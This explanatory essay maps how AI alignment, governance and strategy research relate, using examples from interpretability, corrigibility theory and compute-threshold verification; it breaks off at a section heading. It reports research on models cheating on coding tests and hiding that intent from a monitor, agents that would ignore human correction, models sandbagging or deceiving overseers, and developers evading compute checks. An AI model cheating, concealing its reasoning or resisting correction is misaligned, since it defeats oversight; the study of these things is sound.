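# Technical AI alignment and AI governance: which work belongs together and which can be separated

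## What do technical alignment, AI governance, AI strategy and macrostrategy mean?

Technical AI alignment and AI governance both aim to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. Alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that try to do what their developers or users intend. Governance researchers study the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how companies, states and societies develop and use those systems. The two fields developed in close contact in the 2010s, often in the same institutes and on the same online forums, and people in both still disagree about how much each field depends on the other. Some of this disagreement is verbal, because writers use the main terms differently and some have changed their usage within a year or two.

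### The basic terms

Technical alignment is defined by what an AI system tries to do, so an aligned assistant may still buy the wrong train ticket because it misunderstood the request. A misaligned assistant understands the request but pursues something else. Many researchers keep the definition this narrow so that they can work on the problem without first settling what the world should do with AI. A standard research question is how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot check themselves. One proposal is debate, in which the system defends its answer against a second system, often a copy of itself, and a person judges the exchange even though they could not have judged the answer directly.

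Allan Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, define governance in two ways. Descriptively, governance is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. Normatively, it is a good set of such processes, where "good" usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. One governance question from the slides, which researchers can study without training a model, is how the US government can influence AI companies and how the companies can influence the government.

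AI strategy is the study of which goals and plans would make the arrival of advanced AI go well, given how the technology and the actors behave. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Carrick Flynn (2017) gives an example question from Ben Garfinkel, another researcher in the area: what are the plausible scenarios for AI development, and how do their policy implications differ? AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial machinery did, or jump from roughly the systems of the day to ones more capable than people at nearly everything, and a policy that helps in one case may do nothing in the other.

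Macrostrategy is the study of the broadest questions of priority, such as which risks and kinds of work matter most for the long-term future. One such question is whether the next large grant should go to alignment, arms control for AI or preventing engineered pandemics.

Alignment and governance researchers also share some narrower terms. The alignment tax is the extra expense, delay or loss of performance from building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one; alignment researchers try to reduce it, and governance researchers ask who will bear it. A threat model is an account of how a harm would come about, which researchers use to identify what to prevent. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Technical AI governance means technical analysis and tools that support governance, such as methods for auditing a model.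 Field-building means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on a problem.

### Dafoe's three clusters

In 2017 "strategy" was a broader term than "governance". In a post that year, Flynn, who then managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, defined AI strategy research as the study of how people can best manage the transition to a world with advanced AI, in its political, economic, military and ethical aspects. He also quoted a draft by Dafoe that used "AI strategy" for the whole field and divided it into four clusters: the technical landscape, AI politics, AI governance and AI policy. Eleven months later, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) defined AI governance in almost the same way as Flynn had defined AI strategy research. "Governance" was now the name of the whole field, the old governance cluster had become "ideal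 governance", and policy was no longer a cluster. Flynn no longer endorses his post, but it remains a good record of how people used the terms at the time. Two authors who seem to disagree about whether strategy includes governance may therefore only have learned the terms in different years.

Dafoe's 2018 agenda, the usual reference point for the division, has three clusters. Work on the technical landscape concerns what AI can do, what it might come to do and how fast. Researchers measure inputs such as computing power and talent, and they model progress and try to forecast it. AI politics covers the motives and conflicts of firms, governments, publics and researchers, with topics ranging from job losses within one country to an arms race between several. Ideal governance concerns what people would build if they could cooperate, including the values a global arrangement should serve and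 the institutions that could reassure powerful parties enough to join it.

He compared all this to planning a new city. Someone has to know the price and strength of steel, someone has to understand what the developers, residents and businesses want and how they might interfere with one another, and someone has to draw a master plan good enough for them to agree on. Dafoe drew the clusters around where he expected the "density of conversation" to be greatest, and he thought that most work would have to engage with the other clusters.

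Dafoe uses "AI safety" for technical work only. He includes it in his account of AI governance, as the third part of the technical landscape, after the mapping of possibilities and the assessment of progress. Yet he writes in a footnote to that part that AI safety and AI governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work that beneficial AI requires. He explains in the same footnote that he summarises only the aspects of safety that matter for governance. These include how much safety a given amount of money, talent or testing time produces, and whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

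Dafoe's 2019 slides lack that caveat. They divide the technical landscape into "capabilities, mapping, forecasting, safety", and the fuller list of its topics ends with "AI safety", at the same level as forecasting. Safety and alignment also appear under politics, in a list of near-term problems with algorithms that includes privacy and fairness. Policy returns as a fourth box, which Dafoe describes as translating long-term goals into concrete near-term action. (Jade Leung, who commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, had already noticed that his terms left no room for research on which policies would best carry out a strategy.) Dafoe's longer text supports reading alignment and governance as distinct fields, with governance researchers needing some of the results of safety research, but someone who knew only the slides could fairly take alignment for a branch of governance.

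### Four work groups, and two senses of macrostrategy

A later scheme, from an online forum, sorts people instead of questions. It has four overlapping groups: strategy, governance, technical work and movement building, which includes field-building and funding. Each group approaches interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, differently. A technical researcher asks how to make models easier to interpret, while a governance researcher asks which interpretability policy would suit a particular setting. A strategist asks how to divide money so that interpretability improves the most, and a movement builder asks what the people working on it lack.

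Strategy and governance are the least distinct of these categories. Under this scheme, a strategist might conclude that a country should review its semiconductor supply chains, while a governance researcher would recommend that a particular organisation stop exporting semiconductors to a particular country. The scheme's proposer likened strategy to the executive branch of a government and the other groups to its departments and agencies.

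One reader asked why governance should be separated from strategy, arguing that governance researchers had been thinking about the overall plan as well as its details, and that experts in the two should talk directly and not only through published reports. This reader would count three groups: governance, alignment and field-building. Another asked whether governance workers were now supposed to defer to strategists, as a department defers to the head of government. The proposer replied that the scheme described the field as it stood and prescribed nothing, that "deferring" was too strong, and that a lot of strategic work belongs to neither governance nor alignment, such as forecasts of AI progress based on comparisons with the brain.

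That last reply is right about the topic, but it is a weak defence of the split. Dafoe classifies the same forecasts as governance, as part of the technical landscape. Whether forecasting belongs to strategy or governance therefore depends on which classification one uses, and that choice does not show who has to talk to whom.

People use "macrostrategy" loosely, for two kinds of work. Some estimate key variables one at a time, such as how many years remain before AI matches people at most work, how quickly its abilities will grow after that, and which companies will get there first. Others combine such estimates into a plan, and advocates of this approach complain that far fewer people attempt it. Combining is harder because the variables interact. If an alignment method needs fifteen years of research and the best forecast leaves eight, the method is a poor choice to work on, however sound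 it is. The design of the first very capable systems affects how fast they improve, and that speed affects whether people will have time to supervise them. A forecaster can estimate any one of these quantities with little knowledge of the rest, but combining them requires knowing something about both alignment and politics, so macrostrategy in the planning sense depends on both alignment and governance work.

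### The narrow and the broad use of "AI safety"

"AI safety" causes more trouble than any of the other terms because authors narrow it in two different ways. Some, like Dafoe, use it only for technical work and say "AI risk" when they want to include governance. Others include governance but leave out every harm short of catastrophe. BlueDot Impact's teaching material *What is AI alignment?* warns that "AI safety" intuitively means preventing accidents with AI, but many researchers use it more narrowly.

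Around 2015, people who feared that AI might destroy humanity adopted the label "AI safety", by one insider's account because it also covered respectable problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. When people began using it for those problems too, the original group wanted a more precise term. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on the vocabulary, "alignment" was originally the name for the hard technical problem of making a system that someone can safely delegate to and trust not to act against them. People now use "alignment" in several ways as well. For comparing technical and governance work, it is convenient to use "AI safety" to mean all work to prevent serious harm from AI, since that includes both.

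In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a still broader sense. Their "Safety Conception" counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers algorithmic bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as well as bioterrorism and rogue AI, and it includes both governance proposals and experiments on models. It excludes research on whether an automated decision is a legitimate use of power, or on how AI could enable new forms of political representation, because that research is not about harm.

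Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would accept this definition if someone put it to them, but they object that the field does not act on it. They distinguish the concept people believe they are applying (the "manifest" concept) from the one that determines what they apply the word to (the "operative" concept), and argue that the operative concept of AI safety is narrower than the manifest one.

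Most of their evidence comes from texts. They quote a 2024 study of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe its practitioners as generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, and a paper by several prominent AI researchers, who describe "the AI safety problem" as a threat to human survival or human control. Wikipedia's article on AI safety first defines the field broadly, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, said their main reason for creating it was that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

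Some authors narrow AI safety differently, treating it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in engineered systems, estimating their likelihood and managing them. Defining the field by engineering methods excludes theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power. It also excludes governance proposals, such as licensing models according to the computing power used to train them.

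This evidence shows how people in the field present it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count no papers, grants or conference programmes, so their case about what the field does is weaker. One of their own observations even counts against it. They note that most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and that its central questions have no deep connection to catastrophe in particular. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The narrowness they document is therefore more in the reasons people give for the work than in the work itself.

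Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad concept would reduce more harm. A research community that sets its priorities by expected harm reduction alone can take up any project open to a community restricted to future catastrophes or to one restricted to engineering methods, so it should do better. They say that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it earned on its merits. This is fine if people can compare such different harms reasonably well. If they cannot, a field with a fixed remit might protect speculative work that would otherwise be wrongly passed over, and the argument does not rule that out.

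To people from older safety disciplines, the term "safety", as used in AI, already looks too broad. In safety science, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that, measured against this definition, safety in AI has spread outward to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downward to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They take no side on whether the spread is progress. But by this definition existential risk and injustice are both later additions, which makes it hard to maintain that catastrophe is the original core of safety and that bias and fairness later diluted it.

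### Dependence and shared organisations

Harding and Kirk-Giannini end with practical advice on what researchers should read and where they should work and publish. They want researchers who study toxic output from language models to follow developments in interpretability, and researchers who study deception by AI to draw on work about misinformation. They also want research on social harms and on catastrophic harms to appear at the same venues, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The advice on reading rests on a claim that one kind of research can use another's results, but the advice on venues and teams needs separate reasons.

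Authors often treat whether one field depends on another's findings and whether the two should share institutions as a single question, but the answers can differ. Architects depend on metallurgy but share no offices, journals or funders with metallurgists, because published tables of strength give them what they need. A university's lawyers and chemists share an employer, but neither group waits for the other's findings. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe says that governance researchers need to know how much developers must give up to make AI safe, but he treats safety as a specialised field of its own. Flynn addressed both questions in a single post, arguing that most work on carrying out AI policy had to wait until strategy research advanced, and that strategy researchers would ideally cluster in one or more research groups. One could accept the first claim and still prefer the strategists to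 be spread across a dozen universities.

The two questions also call for different evidence. Governance research depends on alignment research if a governance conclusion would change when an alignment result came out differently. Deciding whether the two groups should share an organisation requires looking at what happened to research quality, funding and reputations when they did.

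## Which alignment research can be done without a view on strategy?

Alignment research can depend on strategy in three ways, and people who argue about whether it is independent often have different ones in mind.

The content of research depends on strategy if nobody can state or answer the question without assuming something about companies or states. For example, estimating how long a delay a company would accept to make its model safer requires assumptions about the company. Researchers can test whether a detector catches a lying model without any such assumptions. The selection of research depends on strategy if choosing the question requires a forecast. A team might build the lie detector because it expects models that can fool their developers within five years, while a team that expects them in fifty might build something else. The value of research depends on strategy if the result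 helps only in some settings, as when a detector works but developers never run it. A researcher can judge value later, but content and selection determine whether the work can start without a view on strategy.

### Christiano's narrow definition

In April 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, tried to isolate a purely technical problem. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant that buys the wrong train ticket by mistake therefore counts as aligned, and teaching it more about trains, or about H, would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called the same property "intent alignment", which is a less confusing name.

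The definition excludes the problem of working out which actions are right. It also excludes locking a hostile system in a secure box, which was part of the older "control problem", because a boxed system may still have the wrong goals. H could be a nurse, a company or a defence ministry. Because the definition doesn't specify who should give the orders, the problem looks separable from governance. The separation is clearest when H is one person. If H is a cabinet whose ministers want opposite things, "what H wants" has no obvious meaning, and Christiano counts clarifying that phrase as part of the alignment problem.

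He drew the boundary there because a broader definition, though defensible, would in his view include many subproblems that are much less urgent and probably need totally different techniques. Whether the techniques differ is a question of content, which anyone can assess by looking at the methods. But the claim about urgency is a forecast of which failures will come soonest and do the most damage, so the boundary of the "purely technical" problem rests partly on a judgement about selection.

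One supporter of Christiano's post restated its definition of alignment as a split between motivation and competence, in which the first step is to make the system try to help and the second is to make it good at helping. Another reader liked the split but objected that it moved urgent problems into the "competence" half, such as helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. He wrote that even using the word "alignment" in Christiano's sense felt like agreeing with Christiano's priorities. Manipulation by other AI systems is urgent only if several powerful systems serving different people or groups are active at the same time, so the disagreement over the definition was partly about what the future will look like. Christiano replied that his definition covered essentially all the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute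 (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment. His reply addresses whose work counts as alignment, but not the complaint about urgency.

A third reader doubted that the definition was clear enough to use. A program that infers a person's goals from their behaviour may end up pursuing something unrelated to those goals if it starts from bad assumptions about people. Two people reading the same code could then disagree about whether the program is trying to help but badly mistaken, or not trying to help at all. Christiano concedes that his definition is "extremely imprecise" and expects a sharper concept to emerge only after significant progress. This is a real weakness in how the problem is defined, but knowing more about governments would not fix it.

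### What a technical peer can check

The split between content and selection is easier to see in actual research than in definitions.

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an interpretability tool called the Jacobian lens. (A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.) The lens identifies the internal patterns that a model is poised to put into words, whether or not it does. The researchers call these patterns collectively the J-space. Once the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic's summary of the work reports that when the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space,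 it still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace described by a theory in neuroscience, in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate thought while the rest goes unnoticed.

A peer who has never thought about AI policy could check nearly all of this. They could check whether the lens shows the intermediate step of a calculation before the model gives its answer, and whether swapping the pattern for France with the one for Japan changes the capital, currency and continent the model gives. They could also check whether disabling the J-space damages reasoning more than disabling an equally large set of randomly chosen patterns.

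Outsiders did some checking of this kind. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchange with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the report changed partly in response to their queries. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction of the lens on an open model. But Anthropic chose its commentators, and a small example on another model tests the tool more than the claims about Claude. Repeating the main experiments would require access to Claude's internals, which Anthropic does not publish. A company's policy therefore restricts who can check the answer to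 a question that is not about companies.

Choosing a research question can depend on a view on strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. Instead, it would look for problems on the "critical path" to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes, and nobody can identify one for AGI without some idea of how AGI will arrive. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and which it can test on today's models.

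Anthropic's researchers studied a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that they had got further with a simple method, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, than with more complex ones. The researchers may have relied on a forecast to decide that test-awareness matters, but once they had the task, they could determine which method worked by measurement alone.

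Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind leave some room for curiosity. They recommend that exploratory projects start in a setting that is useful under many assumptions, have a time limit and end with a proxy task. One critic thought this left too little room, because nobody can predict how the greatest breakthroughs will turn out to be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin restricted to plans that would work within ten years. He is right about the history, but a researcher who follows curiosity still relies on a forecast that there will be time for discoveries to mature.

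Work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors shows the same pattern. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave programming tasks to a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. They had a weaker model read the reasoning and flag any plan to cheat, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. The weaker model was an effective monitor. The team then trained the stronger model, penalizing it for the thoughts that the monitor flagged. Most of the cheating continued, but the stronger model stopped writing down that it meant to cheat.

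To check this, a peer needs the programs and the written reasoning. The peer reads each program to decide whether it cheats, then compares those verdicts with the monitor's flags before and after the penalty. Whether the experiment was worth doing depends on two guesses about the future. One is that models will outgrow people's ability to check their work directly, which is mostly a technical matter. The other is that developers will keep building models that reason in readable text. If a design that reasons in an unreadable form were cheaper, competition might push companies to adopt it, and much of this work would no longer apply. A researcher who picks the project is therefore relying on a view of how companies behave, perhaps without noticing.

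Mathematical work on agents is the furthest from politics in its content. One topic is corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system or switch it off. In the simplest version of the problem, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised in 2016, an agent has a plan whose value to a person is u, but the agent is unsure what u is. It can act at once, which is worth E[u], the agent's probability-weighted average of u; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and let the person decide. A person who knows u will allow the plan only when u is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than E[u] or 0.

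Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 6, so the agent has a reason to leave the off switch alone. If the person is wrong a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which falls to 2 when e reaches 0.4. Above that error rate, the agent expects to do better by ignoring the person.

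Aran Nayebi extended this line of work and summarised his results in December 2025 in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*. He replaced the agent's single score with five in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the assigned task last. He proved that such an agent stays correctable over many steps, and he bounded the chance of a violation when the agent has learned the five scores imperfectly. A mathematician can check the proof, and a machine-learning engineer can ask whether anyone could train a real network to keep the scores in order, without either of them knowing who will own the system.

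Yet the decision to work on theory may depend more on a forecast than the decision to work on either of the other two lines. Proofs about idealised agents take years to be applied to working systems, if they ever are. One defender of mathematical alignment research considers it neglected and perhaps crucial, but admits that it comes too late in many possible futures.

### Ngo's attempt to choose research by its properties

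Researchers might hope to choose projects by some feature of the work itself, without needing a forecast for each choice. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), Richard Ngo tried to find such features. He was mainly responding to the practice of sorting research into "alignment" and "capabilities", where capabilities research makes AI more able. He argues that the distinction works for AI systems but not for research, because one piece of research often serves both ends. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF made models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Similarly, supervision methods catch misbehaviour, but developers will probably also want them for producing training data once unaided people can no longer label a model's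 outputs correctly.

Even researchers who could predict a project's effects might disagree about which effects are good. Ngo attributes this disagreement to their different threat models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and thinks alignment is extremely hard, considers most existing research useless or harmful, while Christiano has defended work on RLHF. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the less they value a modest improvement in obedience and the more they object to the extra capability that comes with it.

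Ngo therefore proposed to judge research by two properties. One is how far it deals with a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare, instead of its average behaviour. The other is whether it seeks to understand how models work, and in particular what goes on inside them ("cognitivist" science) as opposed to patterns in what they do ("behaviourist" science). He put central examples in a grid:

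| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means making models bigger. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that people cannot check unaided, AI control means trying to keep even a hostile system from doing damage, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents. Ngo calls work near the bottom right corner alignment research and work near the top left capabilities research, with a spectrum between them. He says the placement of each field is subjective.

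Researchers can fill in the grid without a forecast, but their reasons for preferring its bottom right corner come from a threat model. Worst-case behaviour deserves most of the attention if a capable system might behave well until it expects to get away with behaving badly. Someone who worries more about millions of slightly wrong medical answers has good reason to improve average behaviour.

The replies relied on a forecast more directly. One reviewer of the post, who favours a mathematical theory that would cover people as well as machines, accepted both of Ngo's properties with some rewording and added two more axes. These were precision and whether research looks at the human side of alignment as well as the AI side, since people are confused about their own preferences. The reviewer also recalled an older rule that anyone assembling a dangerous machine should fit the parts that make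 it dangerous last. By that rule, theory that nobody can yet use to build anything should come first. But the reviewer thought theorists may have to make their work applicable quite soon unless campaigns to pause AI are "massively successful". A mathematician choosing a problem on this basis therefore has to guess whether those campaigns will succeed.

Another reader preferred to define alignment research as work aimed primarily at making AI aligned. He also doubted that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations was important, and thought it might do harm. Ngo partly conceded that point, agreeing that where researchers should aim on the spectrum must also depend on how feasible the work is, which depends on how much time there is.

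He rejected the definition by aims because, under it, someone could read all the interpretability work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, and still not know whether Olah was an alignment researcher. Funders who used it would end up rewarding people for professing the right motives. In the same exchange, Ngo said that Olah had done more than almost anyone to benefit alignment, while another participant called Olah's work interesting but close to irrelevant to it. They disagreed sharply about whether the work was worth choosing, but neither questioned Olah's findings.

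### When progress on one kind of alignment harms another

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges the idea that alignment research is independent of strategy. It questions whether researchers who "improve alignment" are pursuing the same thing, and identifies three concepts of alignment. Under *task reliability*, a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. Under *social judiciousness*, it is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, given where people use it. Under *takeover avoidance*, it is misaligned if it pursues undesirable effects in the world, and the fear is a system capable enough to do so against human resistance. An earlier essay in the same line of thought, *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*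 (Grietzer, 2024), grew out of the AI Objectives Institute's efforts to state its own mission.

Jha and colleagues argue that the concepts conflict because they rest on different threat models. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a face-recognition system misidentifies darker-skinned people. Others come from competence directed at the wrong goal; a takeover would be the extreme case. Making a system more competent reduces the first kind of harm but may increase the second.

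Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. If a team makes a model hallucinate less, a researcher concerned with misinformation counts this as progress because users will repeat fewer false claims. But a researcher concerned with takeover sees that the model now has a more accurate picture of the world, which may include its own situation. Such a model might be better at recognising a test and deliberately underperforming in it, or at deceiving its overseers. On this view, fewer hallucinations could be undesirable without specific countermeasures.

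Suppose, for illustration, that the improvement prevents 100 units of harm from misinformation but raises the probability of a takeover by one in a million. It does more good than harm only if a takeover would cause less than 100 million units of harm. Technical researchers can measure how much hallucination falls and whether the model gets better at spotting tests. But to convert the second measurement into a change in the probability of a takeover, they need a view on whether systems with hostile aims will exist and what their developers will do about them.

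Nobody has shown that the effect in this example exists, let alone that it is large. Jha and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how much methods that reduce hallucination increase the capabilities relevant to scheming. To illustrate that better mathematics scores can come with more falsehoods, they note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that one caused the other. The OpenAI experiment on supervision, which they mention only briefly, supports their argument better. In that experiment, training against flagged thoughts made the model's reasoning look more acceptable and its cheating harder to detect, so the model became more dangerous in terms of takeover avoidance even though its written reasoning had improved by the standard of task reliability.

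Such conflicts may be rare. Jha and colleagues concede that some projects serve several concepts at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. They also mention evaluation by outside parties, but warn that an auditor who is vague about "alignment" may test for demographic bias when the worry was a model that copies itself, or the reverse. They have found no argument in the literature for broad agreement between the concepts, and they think the burden of proof lies with those who claim it. This lets their own position off too easily, because they have shown only that conflicts can occur, not how often, and neither side can yet say whether conflict or agreement is typical.

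One intervention can advance one of the three concepts and set back another, but they are wrong to infer from this that no single ideal could unify them. Lightness and crash protection both belong to a single idea of a good car, even though thicker steel improves protection and adds weight. Designers have to decide how much extra weight a given gain in protection is worth. In alignment, that decision would have to rest on a view about which harms are likely and how bad they are.

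Christiano's definition avoids part of the problem. If a model hallucinates because it lacks the relevant knowledge, he would count that as a failure of competence, so fixing it would not change how aligned the model is. But the fix could still do harm by making a system more capable when nobody has verified its motives, so the definition does not settle whether a researcher should go ahead.

Despite this challenge, the content of alignment research remains mostly independent of strategy, provided that researchers report what they measured. A peer can check the claim "This model made 12 per cent fewer false statements on this test" without any view about takeovers or misinformation, but can't check "This model is more aligned" until someone says which harm they have in mind. The main exceptions are problems with several operators who disagree, and work such as evaluations and safety cases,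 where someone has to decide how safe is safe enough.

Choosing what to research depends on strategy much more than doing the research does. Interpretability, supervision and agent theory each look worthwhile under some forecasts and marginal under others. Some of these forecasts are technical, such as how hard alignment is or whether models will keep reasoning in readable text. Others are about companies, campaigns and how much time remains. But the researcher need not make the forecasts. A doctoral student can prove a theorem about off switches without an opinion on when AGI will arrive, because the supervisor or funder who chose the topic formed one when choosing it.

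## Which technical work belongs with governance?

Some technical problems arise only because somebody has made a rule, or wants to make one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the developer must then notify the European Commission. Before starting on the mathematics, an engineer who wants to check a developer's figure needs to know which operations count, whose records they may see and how large an error the Commission would tolerate, none of which they would need to know to prove a theorem about off switches.

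*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) catalogues problems of this kind. It defines technical AI governance as analysis and tools from the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields that support the governance of AI. Such work can show where action is needed, as when someone who tracks the quality of generated video warns that convincing deepfakes are close. It can help officials compare options, such as requiring developers to register their models or to disclose facts about them. It can also make a rule enforceable, for example by giving outside auditors a reliable way to test a model that they can query but not inspect internally.

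The catalogue is organised by six "capacities" and four "targets". The targets are what a rule might act on: data, computing hardware ("compute"), models and algorithms, and deployment, meaning the system in use. The capacities are what people need to be able to do to govern AI. Assessment is finding out what a system can do and what risks it carries, and access is letting outsiders reach the models and data they need. Verification is confirming a developer's claim. Security is protecting the components against theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Operationalisation is turning a principle or law into a concrete procedure or standard, and ecosystem monitoring is following how AI is developing and what effects it has. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring apply to all four targets at once.

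| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Identifying problematic data; infrastructure and metadata for analysing large datasets; attributing model behaviour to data | Defining chip and cluster specifications for training; classifying workloads | Reliable evaluations; efficient evaluations; evaluations of single and multiple agents | Evaluating downstream impact |
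| Access | Privacy-preserving access to datasets for third parties; keeping evaluation data intact | Providing compute | Third-party access to models | Access to user logs and data |
| Verification | Verifying training data | Verifying chip location; verifying workloads | Verifying model properties; verifying systems that change; proof of learning | Verifiable audits; verifying AI-generated content |
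| Security | Detecting and preventing extraction of training data | Hardware mechanisms for AI security; anti-tamper hardware; enforcing limits on compute use | Preventing model theft; shared governance of models; removing models or making them unlearn | Detecting adversarial attacks; models that resist modification; detecting and authorising dual-use capabilities during use |
| Operationalisation | Turning governance goals into policies and regulatory requirements; correcting deployed systems | (all targets) | (all targets) | (all targets) |
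| Ecosystem monitoring | Clarifying risks; predicting developments and impacts; assessing environmental impacts; mapping supply chains | (all targets) | (all targets) | (all targets) |

Reuel and colleagues do not claim that their list of capacities is complete or that the capacities are cleanly separate, and some of them conflict. Wide access to a model makes it harder to keep the model secure. A device that exposes secret training runs could also let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work. Reuel and colleagues take no position on which policies to adopt, and they expect many governance problems, such as how to give the countries that AI affects a voice in international decisions, to need mostly non-technical answers.

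### Checking a claim about training compute

Suppose a developer tells the Commission that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth below the threshold. To check this, an inspector can convert operations into hardware time. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, ten thousand chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The declared run would then take about 23 days, and a run at the threshold about 29.

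The inspector then learns that the developer rented the 10,000 chips for 60 days, enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. The developer says it trained the model for 23 days and spent the other 37 serving customers. Now the inspector has to find out what the chips were doing, an open problem that Reuel and colleagues list as classifying workloads.

Cloud providers already collect a lot of high-level data about how customers use their machines. Training a model and running it for users may produce different patterns of processor use, so a provider might be able to tell them apart without reading the customer's code or data. Nobody yet knows whether the existing data is good enough for this. Any method would also need updating as chips, software and algorithms change.

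It would also have to work against developers trying to defeat it. A developer could add pointless calculations so that training looks like something else, or divide the work among cloud providers. If a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations were split equally among four providers, each would see only 3 × 10²⁴. The regulator could pool the providers' records, or it could rely on the expense of splitting to deter developers. To rely on expense, it would need to know how much efficiency a developer loses by training across distant clusters, which is another open problem in the catalogue. Few developers would split a run if that doubled the cost, but many would evade the threshold this way if it added only 5 per cent.

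Verification should let an outsider confirm the developer's claim, whereas classification supports the inspector's guess. In one approach, proof of learning, the developer saves snapshots of the model throughout training, and a checker reruns randomly chosen stretches to see whether each snapshot leads to the next. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false and the checker reruns 60 stretches chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. However, chips do not reproduce a calculation exactly, so the checker must allow small differences, which a dishonest developer can exploit. More seriously, the snapshots cover only the run that the developer declared, so the inspector must still account for chips to detect a second, secret run.

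When a developer owns its data centre, there is no cloud provider to question. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an essay for technically trained readers, speculatively suggests counters on the chips, devices on network switches that recognise very large training runs, and equipment that finds hidden data centres by their heat. Ideally the devices would be secure, cheap, respectful of privacy and hard to tamper with. Making them completely tamper-proof may be impossible, but a device that destroys itself when someone interferes with it might be enough.

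The technical work depends most on governance when someone writes the specification. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of 10,000 honest customers, it causes 100 needless investigations, and a regulator has to decide whether that is tolerable. Once the regulator has decided, a cryptographer can work on the problem without any interest in politics. The 2022 essay makes the same point about management. Contractors, grantees or competitors for a prize might solve well-specified problems without knowing the bigger picture, but specifying the problems and judging the proposals takes expertise.

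### Laws that assume missing tools

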